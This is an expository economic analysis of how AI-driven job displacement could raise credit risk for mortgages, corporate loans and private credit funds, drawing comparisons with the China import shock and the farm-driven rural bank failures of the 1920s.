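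The length of unemployment probably matters most in whether lost income leads to default. Möhlmann and Vogel's *Late payments on mortgage loans and unemployment* (2024) found that losing a job in Germany raised the chance of missing a mortgage payment by 2 percentage points, and that the effect grew the longer people were out of work. It also grew sharply where payments took 30 to 40 percent of income. Möhlmann and Vogel had expected a smaller effect than in America because German unemployment insurance replaces 60 to 67 percent of pay for up to a year, and because German lenders can pursue a borrower's other property, which gives people a strong reason to pay the mortgage first.

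Whether a laid-off worker misses a mortgage payment depends on both the time out of work and the size of the payment. Suppose a worker gets $2,150 a month in unemployment benefits, spends $1,800 on essentials and has $5,100 in savings. With a mortgage payment of $1,200, the household is $850 short each month and its savings last six months. With a payment of $2,400, it is $2,050 short and its savings last about two and a half months. A worker who finds a job after three months can therefore keep up with the smaller mortgage but misses a payment on the larger one. US unemployment benefits usually stop after about six months, so neither household could keep paying through a long retraining.

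### Workers displaced by Chinese imports

The closest modern precedent for a concentrated loss of demand for labor is the competition from Chinese imports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. It first led households to borrow more. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) compares American local labor markets between 1999 and 2007, using credit records for millions of people. It measures exposure by shipping costs, which do not depend on how well local firms were doing. Goods that are cheap to ship relative to their value face more foreign competition, and areas that made such goods had more unemployment and slower income growth.

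Household debt more than doubled everywhere in those years, and it grew by about 20 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of areas than in the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for other differences between areas, Barrot and his colleagues estimated that a fairly large increase in exposure (one standard deviation) added 2 to 4 percentage points to debt growth, or about $470 to $950 on an average debt of $23,500. This effect is modest compared with the national boom in borrowing.

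Nearly all of the extra debt came from existing homeowners borrowing more against their houses, mainly where house prices had risen strongly. There was no clear effect on credit card debt. Rising house prices therefore let displaced workers replace some of their lost pay by borrowing. When prices fell after 2007, the extra borrowing stopped, even though Chinese imports kept growing. People in the most affected areas who had borrowed more were more likely to fall behind on their mortgages and face foreclosure.

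Workers whose jobs were not coming back may have borrowed because they expected to be unemployed only briefly. In a separate survey, Barrot and his colleagues found that people in exposed areas consistently underestimated how long unemployment would last. Borrowing makes sense for a household that expects to be back at full pay within a year. The farmers in Messer and Rieder's account who expected low prices to continue gave up sooner, whereas these workers held on and owed more at the end. A laid-off programmer in 2026 could easily mistake a permanent loss of demand for an ordinary slump in hiring, borrow against the house, and keep up with every payment until the money ran out. The default would then come a year or two after the layoff, on a larger loan.

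## Which of today's loans depend on work AI may replace

Few of the people whom AI might displace are behind on their loans today. Mortgage lenders rate many of them among their safest customers because they have had steady jobs and good pay. But an employer that replaces staff with AI cuts its costs, which may make its own debts easier to repay. Software companies are a worrying exception, and many have borrowed from investment funds that are now struggling to pay out investors who want to leave.

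### Borrowers who look safe

A bank that receives a mortgage application usually estimates the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will default within a year. It uses a scoring model, a formula fitted to the records of past borrowers. In those records, people with permanent jobs and high salaries rarely defaulted, so a tax adviser scores better than a waiter. AI can do far more of the tax adviser's work than the waiter's, but the records contain almost no defaults that AI caused.

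Hurlin and Pérignon (2026) found in *The Safe-Tail Paradox* that the households that scoring models rate safest are also the most exposed to losing income because of AI. These borrowers may default because they lose their jobs or because competition from AI holds down their pay, an effect Hurlin and Pérignon call wage compression. The researchers built and ran a borrower-by-borrower stress test, which calculates how a bank's loans would perform in a bad scenario.

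The test used a portfolio of invented loans, calibrated to resemble the French mortgage market. As AI adoption increased in the scenario, the capital the bank needed rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest.

French mortgages could be exposed to AI displacement because French banks lend mainly against income. According to BNP Paribas' *Home loans in France* (2026), the banks decide whether to lend largely by comparing the monthly payments with household income, and defaults have been historically low. Fewer than 2 percent of French home loans were non-performing (seriously overdue or unlikely to be repaid) between mid-2023 and the third quarter of 2025. BNP Paribas also notes that this record of lending to people with stable incomes lets the banks hold less capital against the loans.

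A pay cut can undo that protection even if no one loses a job. Suppose a couple brings home €4,000 a month and pays €1,400 on the mortgage, which is 35 percent of their income, the usual French limit. If their pay drops 15 percent to €3,400, the same payment takes 41 percent, and they would no longer qualify for the same loan.

### The same job shock in two classes

Lenders work out the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt they would lose and the amount owed. *Differential Privacy for Credit Risk Model* (2021) gives this standard formula and adds up the results for all borrowers.

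Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion each to a safe and a risky class of homeowners, and loses 20 percent of what a borrower owes when that borrower defaults. In a normal year, 0.2 percent of the safe class and 3 percent of the risky class default. If AI displaces 5 percent of the borrowers in each class, and losing a job raises a borrower's chance of default by 6 percentage points, the default rate of each class rises by 0.3 points (5 percent of 6).

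| | Safe class | Risky class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default rate before | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Default rate after | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Expected loss before | $0.4 million | $6.0 million |
| Expected loss after | $1.0 million | $6.6 million |
| Rise in expected loss | $0.6 million (150%) | $0.6 million (10%) |

Expected losses rise by 150 percent in the safe class and 10 percent in the risky class, but the increase is $600,000 in both. Even if AI displaced twice as many people in the safe class, the expected loss there would be $1.6 million, about a quarter of the loss in the risky class. If the bank earns 1 percent a year on its mortgages after costs, the safe class brings in $10 million a year, which easily covers the expected loss in either case.

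But most banks have lent far more to safe borrowers than to risky ones. If the bank had lent $9 billion to the safe class and $1 billion to the risky one, the shock in the table would add $5.4 million of expected losses on the safe loans and $0.6 million on the risky ones. The bank's $100 million of yearly earnings would cover the combined $6 million many times over.

Only a much worse shock would cause serious trouble. Suppose AI displaced 20 percent of the safe borrowers, each was out of work long enough to add 15 percentage points to the chance of default, and falling house prices raised the share of each defaulted loan that the bank loses to 40 percent. The default rate among safe borrowers would be 3.2 percent, and the bank would lose about $115 million on them alone. That is more than it earns in a year, so it would start to use up its capital.

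### Why required capital rises fastest for the safest loans

Regulators require banks to hold capital against losses far worse than the expected ones. Under the international Basel rules, a large bank with approved models calculates the capital for a mortgage from its own estimate of the default risk:

capital = amount owed × share lost × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + 0.387 × 3.09) ÷ 0.922) − PD]

PD is the probability of default. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The 3.09 stands for a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, and the other two numbers reflect how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The part before the minus sign is the share of borrowers who would default in that year. Subtracting PD removes the defaults the bank already expects and should cover from its earnings.

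In this formula, the terrible year raises the default rate about 17-fold in the safe class, from 0.2 to 3.4 percent, but less than 8-fold in the risky class, from 3 to 23 percent. Required capital is therefore very sensitive to small changes in a low default rate. On $1 billion of loans to each class in the table, required capital would rise from $6.4 million to $12.5 million for the safe class and from $39.8 million to $42.0 million for the risky one. The safe class needs almost three times as much extra capital, even though the extra expected loss is the same in both.

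The sixfold result compares two increases in required capital, so it does not mean that the safest loans end up needing six times their old capital, or more capital than the riskiest. It also depends on the scenario's assumption about how strongly exposure to AI cuts incomes. The defaults are hypothetical, because the borrowers are invented and the shock has not happened.

Evidence on jobs also suggests that the shock is some way off. In the American payroll study, the losses fell on workers in their early twenties, few of whom have a mortgage. Some of the most exposed borrowers may even earn more if AI mainly speeds up their work. *Resilient but recalibrating*, an account of a discussion among senior credit executives, reports that high earners were repaying well while strain was rising among people on low incomes. Until displacement reached high earners, lenders would see this pattern whether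 or not Hurlin and Pérignon are right.

To check how exposed its mortgages are to AI job losses, a bank would need to know what its borrowers do for a living. Hurlin and Pérignon call for stress tests that include occupational exposure to AI, according to HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*. Anderson and Kogler, who write for the mortgage analytics firm RiskSpan, say that American records of borrowers' occupations are too incomplete to use, so they use the location of the house instead. This is a crude substitute, since a nurse and a programmer may live on the same street.

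### Who could absorb a job loss

Safe borrowers may also cope better with losing a job, and the example above ignored this by giving both classes the same 6 points. In January 2026, Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, published an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could manage a forced change of job. These occupations cover 95.9 percent of the American workforce. The index has four components:

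- Savings. This is the typical worker's wealth apart from a home, business or vehicle, minus unsecured debts such as credit cards.
- Transferable skills. An occupation scores well if its skills resemble those used in other occupations, especially large or growing ones.
- Local labor market. Workers score better if they tend to live where there are many jobs per square mile.
- Age. An occupation scores worse if many of its workers are 55 or older, because older people find it harder to get new jobs.

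Manning and Aguirre measured how far each occupation was from the average on each of the four components, weighted them equally and converted the result into a ranking from 0 to 100. Workers in an occupation ranked 75 have higher adaptive capacity than 75 percent of American workers. Manning and Aguirre then compared this ranking with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Most of them do clerical work, as these examples from Manning and Aguirre show:

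| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

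Of the four components, savings are the most strongly linked with exposure, at 0.59. This helps mortgage lenders, because borrowers with savings defaulted much less often in the American household survey. If savings halved the effect of a job loss in the safe class, the default rate in the example would rise from 0.2 to 0.35 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

The link between exposure and transferable skills is much weaker, at 0.23. Accountants, programmers and financial advisers have plenty of savings but only middling scores on the index, because their skills are specialized or many of them are older. They could pay the mortgage for a while but might still not find comparable work. The studies that Manning and Aguirre review also have conflicting findings on whether education protects people. In one, displaced workers with a bachelor's degree took wage cuts of about 20 percent, compared with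 3 percent for high school dropouts, but another found smaller losses among the better educated.

The index was not designed to predict defaults, and it leaves out the size of the mortgage. An analyst with $40,000 in savings and a $4,000 monthly payment could cover 10 months of payments, while a clerk with $15,000 and a $1,000 payment could cover 15. The index's treatment of age may also be backwards for lenders, since many homeowners over 55 have repaid much of their loan. The scores are averages, so an occupation with high typical savings still includes people who recently bought a large house and have almost nothing saved.

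*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a companion article for Brookings by Manning, Aguirre and Mark Muro, argues that forecasts of job loss should account for differences in that capacity. Exposure alone is an inadequate guide, but the four components of adaptive capacity come from studies of ordinary layoffs, after which most of a worker's skills were still in demand elsewhere. Manning and Aguirre warn that their measure of transferable skills could mislead if AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations at once.

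The investment bank Morgan Stanley is less worried, and its *How Banks Can Benefit From AI* (2026) forecasts that AI-related job losses in Europe will fall mostly on workers who are unlikely to cause major repayment problems. That is reasonable for the mild shock in the table, where savings and the lender's earnings absorb the losses. It is less convincing for a long shock, because borrowers with good credit scores would use up their savings while all looking for the same kind of job.

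### How European banks rate exposed companies

Banks have so far treated AI as good news for most of the companies they lend to. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that the European Central Bank published in October, uses the euro area's register of bank loans to companies. For every loan above €25,000, the register includes the bank's estimate of the borrower's probability of default. The paper covers unlisted companies in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from early 2021 to the end of 2024, with about 6.8 million observations.

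They ranked industries by AI exposure and measured public attention to AI from Google searches and views of Wikipedia pages, which rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. When attention rose by one standard deviation, banks' estimates of default risk in the most exposed quarter of industries fell by about 5 percent relative to other industries. The change is proportional, so a bank that had put a company's chance of default at 2 percent would put it at 1.9 percent.

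The cut was about 7 percent for companies that spend relatively little on labor and only about 3 percent for those that rely on it heavily. Buchetti and colleagues explain that AI offers savings to a company that uses labor as one input among many, but is as much a threat as a saving where labor is central to what the company sells. A factory with a large accounts department can save money on its accounts, while an accounting firm's customers may start using AI to do their own. Banks that specialized in an industry were more optimistic, cutting their estimates for highly exposed borrowers by 11 to 16 percent more than other banks lending to the same company. A long relationship with the borrower made no difference.

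Within the exposed industries, banks became relatively less favorable to the companies with the largest sales. For the same rise in attention, the market leader's estimated risk rose by about 8 percent relative to that of the smallest company in its market. For example, if a small firm's estimated risk falls from 3 to 2.7 percent and the leader's falls from 1 to 0.97 percent, both look safer, but the leader's risk goes from a third of the small firm's to 36 percent of it, a relative rise of 8 percent. A possible reason is that AI makes it cheaper for small rivals to do what only the leader could once afford.

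Lending changed in the same direction. Compared with the smallest competitor, the leader used about 3.8 percent less credit, and the chance that one of its banking relationships would end in a given quarter rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 7.1 percent. The study can't separate the banks' decisions from the companies' own, so some of this may reflect leaders choosing to borrow less. Larger companies also lost part of their advantage in paying on time over the following year, even after allowing for the risk that banks had already assigned to them. So the banks were right about the direction in which risk was moving, though they may have been reacting to early signs of trouble.

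It is less clear that the banks were right to treat exposed industries as safer overall. Buchetti and colleagues say that the period since ChatGPT's release is too short to tell, and that specialist banks' disagreements with other lenders did not predict who was right. Their data also end in 2024, before AI agents could complete much paid work unaided. Many banks use the same risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need, so they would hold too little if an industry looked safer than it was.

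American banks are making similar distinctions between companies. GlobeSt's *AI exposure emerges as factor in bank lending decisions* (2026) reports that in a January Federal Reserve survey, most banks were less likely to lend to businesses that AI was harming. A moderate net share were more likely to approve loans to firms that benefited from AI, and lending standards for other firms had barely changed.

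### When the employer gains and the worker loses

Replacing workers with AI can make lending to their employer safer and lending to the workers riskier, because wages are a cost to the company and income to its employees. For example, a company might have 100 employees earning €50,000 each, with €500,000 a year left after paying all its costs except interest, which is €250,000. If AI replaces ten of the employees, saving €500,000 a year in wages and costing €100,000, the company has €900,000 to pay the same interest. Its loan now looks much safer, but the ten former employees still owe their mortgages and have lost the wages they used to pay them.

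A bank that had lent to both the company and the ten workers might gain or lose overall, depending on whether the workers found new jobs. The company's gain may not last, because competitors can buy the same AI and cut their prices, which passes part of the €400,000 to customers. If enough employers cut jobs, they also lose sales, because the workers each one lays off were customers of the others, as in the trap of the ten firms.

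Buchetti and colleagues record what banks expected to happen to real companies over the following year, whereas Hurlin and Pérignon calculate what would happen to imaginary households in a scenario that may never occur. The lower estimates for companies don't measure whether their former staff can repay. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) found that the quality of euro area banks' loans was still sound, but noted that weaker demand for labor might strain vulnerable households.

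### Private credit and software companies

Many of the software companies that could lose per-user subscriptions to AI have borrowed through private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make to companies without a bank or the public bond market. These lenders liked software companies because subscriptions had brought in steady income for years, much as mortgage lenders like salaried professionals for their steady pay.

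American private credit funds held about $1.9 trillion in 2025, up from $240 billion in 2012, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in *Private credit is making big promises but can it keep them?* (Kilgour, 2026). Only part of that went to software, and *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026) reports that new direct lending to software companies owned by private equity firms is declining, with a few exceptions.

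Lenders that stay in the market try to choose borrowers more carefully. *Private debt managers filter AI risk in software lending* (Shperlik, 2026) describes managers who keep the loan small relative to the company's value, measure its cash flow directly and check it against their own data. A low ratio of loan to value protects the lender only while the company keeps its value. A company that is worth $500 million and owes $200 million has a ratio of 40 percent. If its value halves because investors decide that AI can copy its product, the ratio rises to 80 percent without any new borrowing.

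The company may still be paying its interest, but private loans usually fall due in one large payment after several years. A new lender that stuck to 40 percent would offer only $100 million, and the company would have to find the other $100 million itself. Farmers in the 1920s faced the same problem when land prices fell before their balloon payments were due. The collateral is also worse than farmland, because a bankrupt software company leaves behind mainly code and customer contracts, which lose value quickly when customers leave.

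Defaults on private loans are hard to count because a lender can put off a default by letting a struggling company add its interest to the debt instead of paying in cash. Patient mortgage lenders also put off defaults in 1921. In early 2026, strategists at the bank UBS raised their worst-case forecast for private credit defaults from 13 to 15 percent because of AI, according to a Bloomberg report that the market strategist Ed Yardeni cites. Yardeni thought that AI might cause a credit crunch in private credit but was not very worried about a recession.

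Suppose a fund has $100 million from investors and $50 million from a bank, and has lent out all $150 million. If 15 percent of the loans default and the fund recovers half of what those borrowers owe, it loses $11.25 million, or about 11 percent of its investors' money. That would wipe out roughly a year's interest after the fund's own costs, but the fund would survive.

Withdrawals could do more damage than defaults. Many of these funds are semi-liquid, meaning investors can ask for their money back every quarter even though the loans take years to repay. In the second quarter of 2026, investors in Blackstone's $79 billion private credit fund asked to withdraw 10 percent of their shares, and the fund paid out 5 percent, its limit, Kilgour reports. He warns against treating all such funds alike, because those that make small, short-term loans to many businesses get their money back much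 faster.

A fund's cap on withdrawals prevents a forced sale of loans, but it can encourage investors to ask for more than they want. An investor who needs $50,000 and expects the fund to pay only half of each request has a reason to ask for $100,000. Others see the total rise and join the queue. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026), on research by the finance professors Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng, describes conditions like those of a bank run, with high withdrawal requests, too little new money coming in, loans that the funds can't easily sell, and expensive bank borrowing.

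The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that research, reports that in the second quarter the 52 funds covered paid out more than they took in for the first time and held back $10.7 billion of withdrawal requests. The figures are second-hand, but they fit what happened at Blackstone. They do not show that AI caused the withdrawals, since investors could also be reacting to higher interest rates elsewhere or to the caps themselves.

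Borrowing to pay the investors who leave makes the fund riskier for those who stay. If the example fund attracts no new money and borrows to pay out 5 percent of its investors' remaining stake each quarter, after a year it has about $81 million from investors and $69 million from the bank. The same $11.25 million loss would then cost the remaining investors 14 percent of their stake.

Banks are better protected than the investors. The bank in the example gets its money back first, so the fund's loans would have to lose more than half their value before the bank lost anything. But the ECB warns that banks could be hurt through their strong links with funds and other non-banks. Large American banks had also committed around $450 billion to companies in the AI business by late 2025, according to the Chicago Fed's *AI tail risk for banks*. Unlike the loans to older software companies, which are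 in danger if AI works too well, these loans are in danger if AI earns too little.

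## How farm distress brought down rural banks, and whether it spread

Rural banks in the 1920s faced the same two dangers that private credit funds face today: borrowers who couldn't repay and savers who wanted their money back. Between 1921 and 1929, 5,712 American banks suspended, meaning that they closed because of financial trouble. The number of active banks fell by less than that, from 28,885 in 1920 to 23,712 in 1929, because some suspended banks reopened and new banks opened. The worst year was 1926, when 976 banks suspended, six years after farm prices began to collapse.

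Wheelock (1991), in *Regulation and Bank Failures*, reports that 4,515 of the suspensions, or 79 percent, happened in towns with fewer than 2,500 people. In an average year about 2.5 percent of the banks in those towns failed, compared with 1.3 percent in larger places. Most failures were in the Midwest and the South, and very few were in the Northeast or California.

### Banks that lent heavily in the boom

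Most economic historians attribute these failures to losses on farm loans. In *Why Do Banks Fail?*, Alston, Grove and Wheelock (1994) compared rural banks state by state and found that failure rates were highest where farm acreage and land values had risen most before 1920, because those states suffered the worst farm distress afterward. But states also differ in their laws, crops and cities, so later researchers compared counties.

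Lending was local, so counties can be compared to see how credit affected land prices and bank failures. Banks could not open branches in other states, and few farmers could travel far to borrow. Rajan and Ramcharan (2012), in *The Anatomy of a Credit Crisis*, used the number of banks in a county to measure how easily people there could get credit. Land prices rose higher by 1920 in counties with more banks, especially where local crop prices had also risen a lot. After the crash, land prices fell further in those counties and more banks failed. Good farmland may both attract banks and raise land prices, so Rajan and Ramcharan used differences in banking rules to isolate the effect of credit.

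They also point out that farm incomes, which fell by 60 percent between 1919 and 1921, had recovered to their 1916 level by 1922 and were 45 percent above it by 1929. Banks kept failing anyway. Farmers had borrowed as if their incomes would stay at the 1919 level, which they never reached again.

Jaremski and Wheelock (2018), in *Banking on the Boom, Tripped by the Bust*, followed about 11,900 state-chartered banks and 3,000 national banks in farm counties of the South, Midwest and Great Plains. National banks had federal charters and stricter limits on lending against land. For each county, Jaremski and Wheelock built an index from the crops it grew in 1910 and the national prices of those crops. For example, if a county earned half its crop income from cotton and half from corn, and cotton tripled in price while corn doubled, its index rose from 1 to 2.5. A local bank could hardly affect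 the national price of cotton, so the index measures a shock from outside the county.

When a county's index doubled, its state banks increased their loans by about 24 percent. Banks that opened during the war lent even more aggressively and accounted for a third of the growth in loans between 1914 and 1920. Most of them opened in towns that had no bank.

Banks that had grown with the boom were more likely to close in the bust:

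- Land prices. If farmland in the county had doubled in value during the 1910s, a state bank's chance of closing between 1920 and 1924 was 10.8 percentage points higher than if land had not risen. For a national bank it was 7.2 points higher.
- Age. State banks that opened before 1914 were 5 to 8 points less likely to close than those that opened between 1918 and 1920.
- Loan growth. A bank that had expanded its loans by 77 percent, the average for 1914 to 1920, was 1.4 points more likely to close than one that hadn't grown. Roughly 15 percent of the banks in this comparison closed.

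Jaremski and Wheelock counted mergers and name changes as closures, so these figures overstate outright failures, though many banks merged because they were in trouble.

Bank closures also pushed land prices down further, since fewer banks meant fewer loans for farm buyers. By 1925, land had lost an average of 35 percent of its value, and a county with one or two more state bank closures than another had lost about 2 percentage points more. Falling land prices could have caused the closures, so Jaremski and Wheelock also estimated each county's risk of closures from its banks' 1920 balance sheets. The closures seem to have had a real but modest effect on land prices, and most of the fall had other causes.

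### How much farm mortgage debt banks held

Banks held few farm mortgages, which makes it hard to blame those loans for the bank failures. A 1942 government study by Horton and colleagues, cited by Jaremski and Wheelock, found that in 1920 private individuals held 70 percent of farm mortgage debt, banks about 15 percent, life insurance companies 11 percent and the federal land banks 3 percent. Messer and Rieder report that real estate loans of every kind made up only 7.3 percent of commercial banks' assets in 1919.

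The imaginary bank with $1 million of assets and $100,000 of capital would have $73,000 in such loans. If half of those borrowers defaulted and the bank recovered half of what they owed, it would lose about $18,000. That loss would be painful, but the bank would still have more than four fifths of its capital.

Mortgage lenders were also often first in line to be repaid. According to Rajan and Ramcharan, a buyer in the boom might put down only 10 percent of the price, borrow 50 percent from a bank and cover the rest with a second mortgage, often from the seller. On a $12,000 farm, the bank would lend $6,000 and the seller $4,800. If the land then lost 27 percent of its value, the average fall across the states between 1920 and 1925, it would sell for $8,760. The bank would get its $6,000 back, and the seller would get only $2,760 of the $4,800 owed.

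But besides mortgages, local banks made farmers loans for seed, livestock and machinery, sometimes with no collateral and sometimes against animals and equipment that had also lost value. Suppose a farmer owes an insurance company $6,000 on his land and the bank $800 for seed and a tractor. If the land sells for $5,500, the insurer takes all the money, and the bank is left with a claim on a used tractor. A foreclosure by an insurance company could therefore cost a local bank money even though the bank held no mortgage.

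These other loans make the asset-side account much more plausible than the 15 percent alone does, but the question remains open because it is hard to know how much banks lost on them.

### How money drained out of farm towns

Messer and Rieder offer another explanation, the funding channel, in which banks failed because their deposits disappeared. Deposits could disappear without a panic. Suppose the farmers around the imaginary bank's town sell $500,000 of crops and livestock a year to buyers elsewhere. They spend $440,000 on goods made elsewhere and send another $60,000 out of town in interest and taxes, so money enters and leaves the town at the same rate.

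If farm prices halve, only $250,000 comes in. The farmers cut their outside purchases to $290,000 but still owe the $60,000, so the town loses $100,000 in a year. That money comes out of their accounts, and the bank's deposits fall from $900,000 to $800,000. The bank pays out its cash in the first year and sells its bonds in the second. By the third it has only farm loans left, which are hard to sell. It is now in danger of closing, although no borrower has defaulted and no depositor has lost confidence.

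A congressional commission found that banks in agricultural counties lost 11 percent of their deposits between May 1920 and April 1921, compared with 5.2 percent in partly agricultural counties and 4.4 percent in the others. The commission described farmers drawing on their accounts to pay local merchants, who then paid wholesalers and manufacturers in the cities. Banks in the agricultural counties made up some of the loss by increasing their loans from the Federal Reserve by 57 percent and those from their correspondents, the larger city banks that kept their reserves, by 66 percent.

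Deposits also fell when families lost their farms. They had to live on their savings until someone found work, and if they left the county, they took the rest with them.

To compare this drain with the damage from bad loans, Messer and Rieder needed a measure of farm distress for each county and year. They took it from the records of a federal work-relief project, whose staff used county deeds in 1936 and 1937 to trace who had owned each farm. The results cover 485 counties through 1935, in some cases starting as early as 1900.

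Messer and Rieder used involuntary farm transfers as a proxy for loan losses and changes in bank deposits as a proxy for lost funding. Where crop prices fell further, more farms went through involuntary transfers and banks lost more of their deposits. Bank suspensions were more strongly tied to deposit withdrawals than to involuntary transfers, particularly among state banks. In the 2025 version of the work, Messer and Rieder conclude that both channels hurt the banks, but that the loss of stable funding was the main driver.

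The funding channel may have been less dominant than it appears. Depositors may have left some banks because they knew the loans were bad, which would make the withdrawals partly a symptom of those loans. Foreclosures are also a rough measure of loan losses, since they don't directly record unpaid loans for seed and livestock. If those losses were large, the comparison would attribute some of their effect to withdrawals. Bank closures could also have caused some of the measured fall in deposits, because a closed bank may drop out of its county's total.

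Messer and Rieder partly answer these objections. Deposits followed crop prices much more closely than they followed foreclosures, and the link to crop prices held when they left out South Dakota, which had a banking panic in 1924. They also found that, among individual banks in 20 states, those that lost deposits in one year were more likely to close afterward. This answers the last objection, but depositors may still have left because they correctly judged that their bank was in trouble.

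Federal officials also recorded why national banks failed. Of 235 suspensions between 1920 and 1926, they attributed 54 to withdrawals or exhausted reserves and 37 to losses on loans or securities. They attributed another 44 to local farm depression, which could mean either withdrawals or losses, and the rest to causes such as bad management and fraud. An official might record the withdrawals that closed a bank without mentioning the bad loans that had frightened its depositors. The funding channel probably mattered a great deal, but these records don't show whether it caused a third of the failures or two thirds.

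### Why a bad year in one town could close its bank

Rural banks were small and depended on the farms around them. Federal law kept national banks from opening branches, and most states banned or severely restricted branching by the banks they chartered. As a result, the country had far more banks than it would otherwise have needed. North Dakota had one for every 756 people.

Branches would have spread the risk. Suppose 100 towns each have a separate bank with $1 million of assets and $100,000 of capital. If farm trouble in 25 of the towns costs each of their banks 15 percent of its assets, all 25 fail. A single bank with a branch in every town would lose the same $3.75 million in total, but it would have $10 million of capital and survive. Branches would have helped less in 1920, when nearly every crop fell in price at once. A bank with branches only in Iowa would still have been in trouble,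 while a bank with city branches would have done better.

Few small banks could turn to the Federal Reserve for cash. National banks had to join it, but state banks could choose, and as late as 1929 fewer than one in ten had joined. The congressional figures show that member banks in farm counties borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve to pay their depositors. Messer and Rieder found that public lending of this kind made banks more stable. Jaremski and Wheelock, however, found no clear sign that membership weakened the link between the land boom and closures. This may be because a Federal Reserve loan replaces a bank's lost deposits but doesn't cover its losses on bad loans.

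Some states also made matters worse with deposit insurance. Eight had set up systems that promised to repay depositors if a bank failed. Depositors who expect repayment have no reason to check how their bank lends, and the owners of a nearly ruined bank are tempted to take big risks.

Suppose losses have reduced a bank's capital to $5,000, and it can make a risky loan with an even chance of earning $20,000 or losing $40,000. The loan loses $10,000 on average. But the owners can lose only their remaining $5,000, so they gain $7,500 on average, and the insurance fund or the depositors bear the other $35,000 if the loan fails. Many states could make a failed bank's shareholders pay in an extra sum, which should have discouraged such loans, but Jaremski and Wheelock found little sign that this rule restrained lending in the boom.

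Kansas offers the clearest comparison because state banks there could choose whether to join the deposit insurance fund. The state tried to prevent excessive risk-taking by requiring insured banks to hold capital worth at least 10 percent of their deposits, pay no more than a fixed rate of interest, and pass an inspection. Even so, Wheelock reports that between 1920 and 1926 insured banks failed at twice the rate of uninsured state banks and nearly six times the rate of national banks. The fund paid depositors in full at 29 failed banks and paid nothing at 88.

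Reckless bankers may have been more eager to join the insurance systems, so insurance may not have caused the whole difference. Wheelock therefore compared counties, allowing for how badly their farms were doing, and still found higher failure rates where more banks had insurance. Alston, Grove and Wheelock found a similar pattern across states. Jaremski and Wheelock found one across individual banks, where a given rise in land prices increased the risk of closure four times as much for insured banks as for uninsured ones. Because the three comparisons agree, it is fairly safe to say that these systems added to the failures.

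### What the loss of horses could have added

None of these studies separates the effect of the decline in horses from other causes of low crop prices. The county indexes use national prices, so a fall in the price of oats counts the same whether it came from the decline in horses or from weak exports. The indexes cover eleven crops but leave out hay, one of the main crops that horses ate.

Replacing horses explains very little of the price collapse of 1920 and 1921, so it can't have caused much of the banks' early trouble. But about 60 percent of the suspensions came between 1925 and 1929, when the land that horses no longer needed was adding more to the supply of crops. Lower prices for corn, oats and hay would have kept some farmers from catching up on their debts, and some banks probably failed as a result. Still, the best predictors of which banks closed were the land boom, the bank's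 age and how fast it had lent, all of which date from the 1910s.

Cars may have harmed village banks more directly. Wheelock notes a common argument that better roads and the spread of cars and trucks let farmers bank in larger towns, where terms were better and they had other business. A village bank that had been the only one within reach of a wagon then had to compete with bigger banks. If so, cars took away some of the bank's customers, as well as lowering the price of what the remaining customers sold.

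### Nine years without a national crisis

The bank failures of the 1920s did not amount to systemic stress. The suspended banks held about $1.6 billion in deposits in total, while all American banks held more than $50 billion by the end of the decade. Depositors elsewhere therefore noticed very little as a fifth of the country's banks disappeared over nine years. Most of the economy outside farming was growing, so city banks had good borrowers, and money that left the farm towns often ended up in city accounts.

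Panics broke out in some places. The Sioux Falls National Bank in South Dakota closed on a Friday in January 1924 with $2.5 million of deposits. Its customers' alarm spread to the city's Trust and Savings Bank, which had about $5 million and closed by the following Monday, according to newspaper reports collected in *Sioux Falls Trust and Savings Bank (Sioux Falls, SD)*. Minnesota had a local panic in late 1923, and about a quarter of New Mexico's banks closed between October 1923 and February 1924. Federal Reserve support helped restore confidence in New Mexico. Each of these panics stayed within its region.

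The damage lasted longest in the places where the banks had failed. Rajan and Ramcharan found that counties where credit had been plentiful before the crash still had lower land prices and fewer banks decades later. A new bank could replace the building and the capital fairly quickly, but not easily what the old banker had known about which farmers paid their debts.

### The debate over farming and the Great Depression

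Farm distress may have weakened the country in ways that showed only after 1929. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz traced the first wave of bank runs, in late 1930, to farming areas where people had already watched banks fail for years. They argued that fear spread from there to other depositors and that the Federal Reserve did too little to stop it. But much of that first wave followed the collapse of Caldwell and Company, a Nashville investment firm that controlled many southern banks. Caldwell failed mainly because it had overextended itself in securities and company takeovers, rather than because of unpaid farm loans.

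Trouble at country banks could also reach the cities, because when many small banks needed cash at once, they withdrew the reserves they kept at city correspondent banks. Calomiris, Jaremski and Wheelock (2019), in *Interbank Connections, Contagion and Bank Distress in the Great Depression*, found that once the Federal Reserve existed, banks adjusted their cash and capital less in response to this risk. They suggest that the most connected banks kept weaker reserves because they expected the Federal Reserve to provide cash in an emergency. These links existed throughout the 1920s but became dangerous only when banks in many regions withdrew reserves at the same time.

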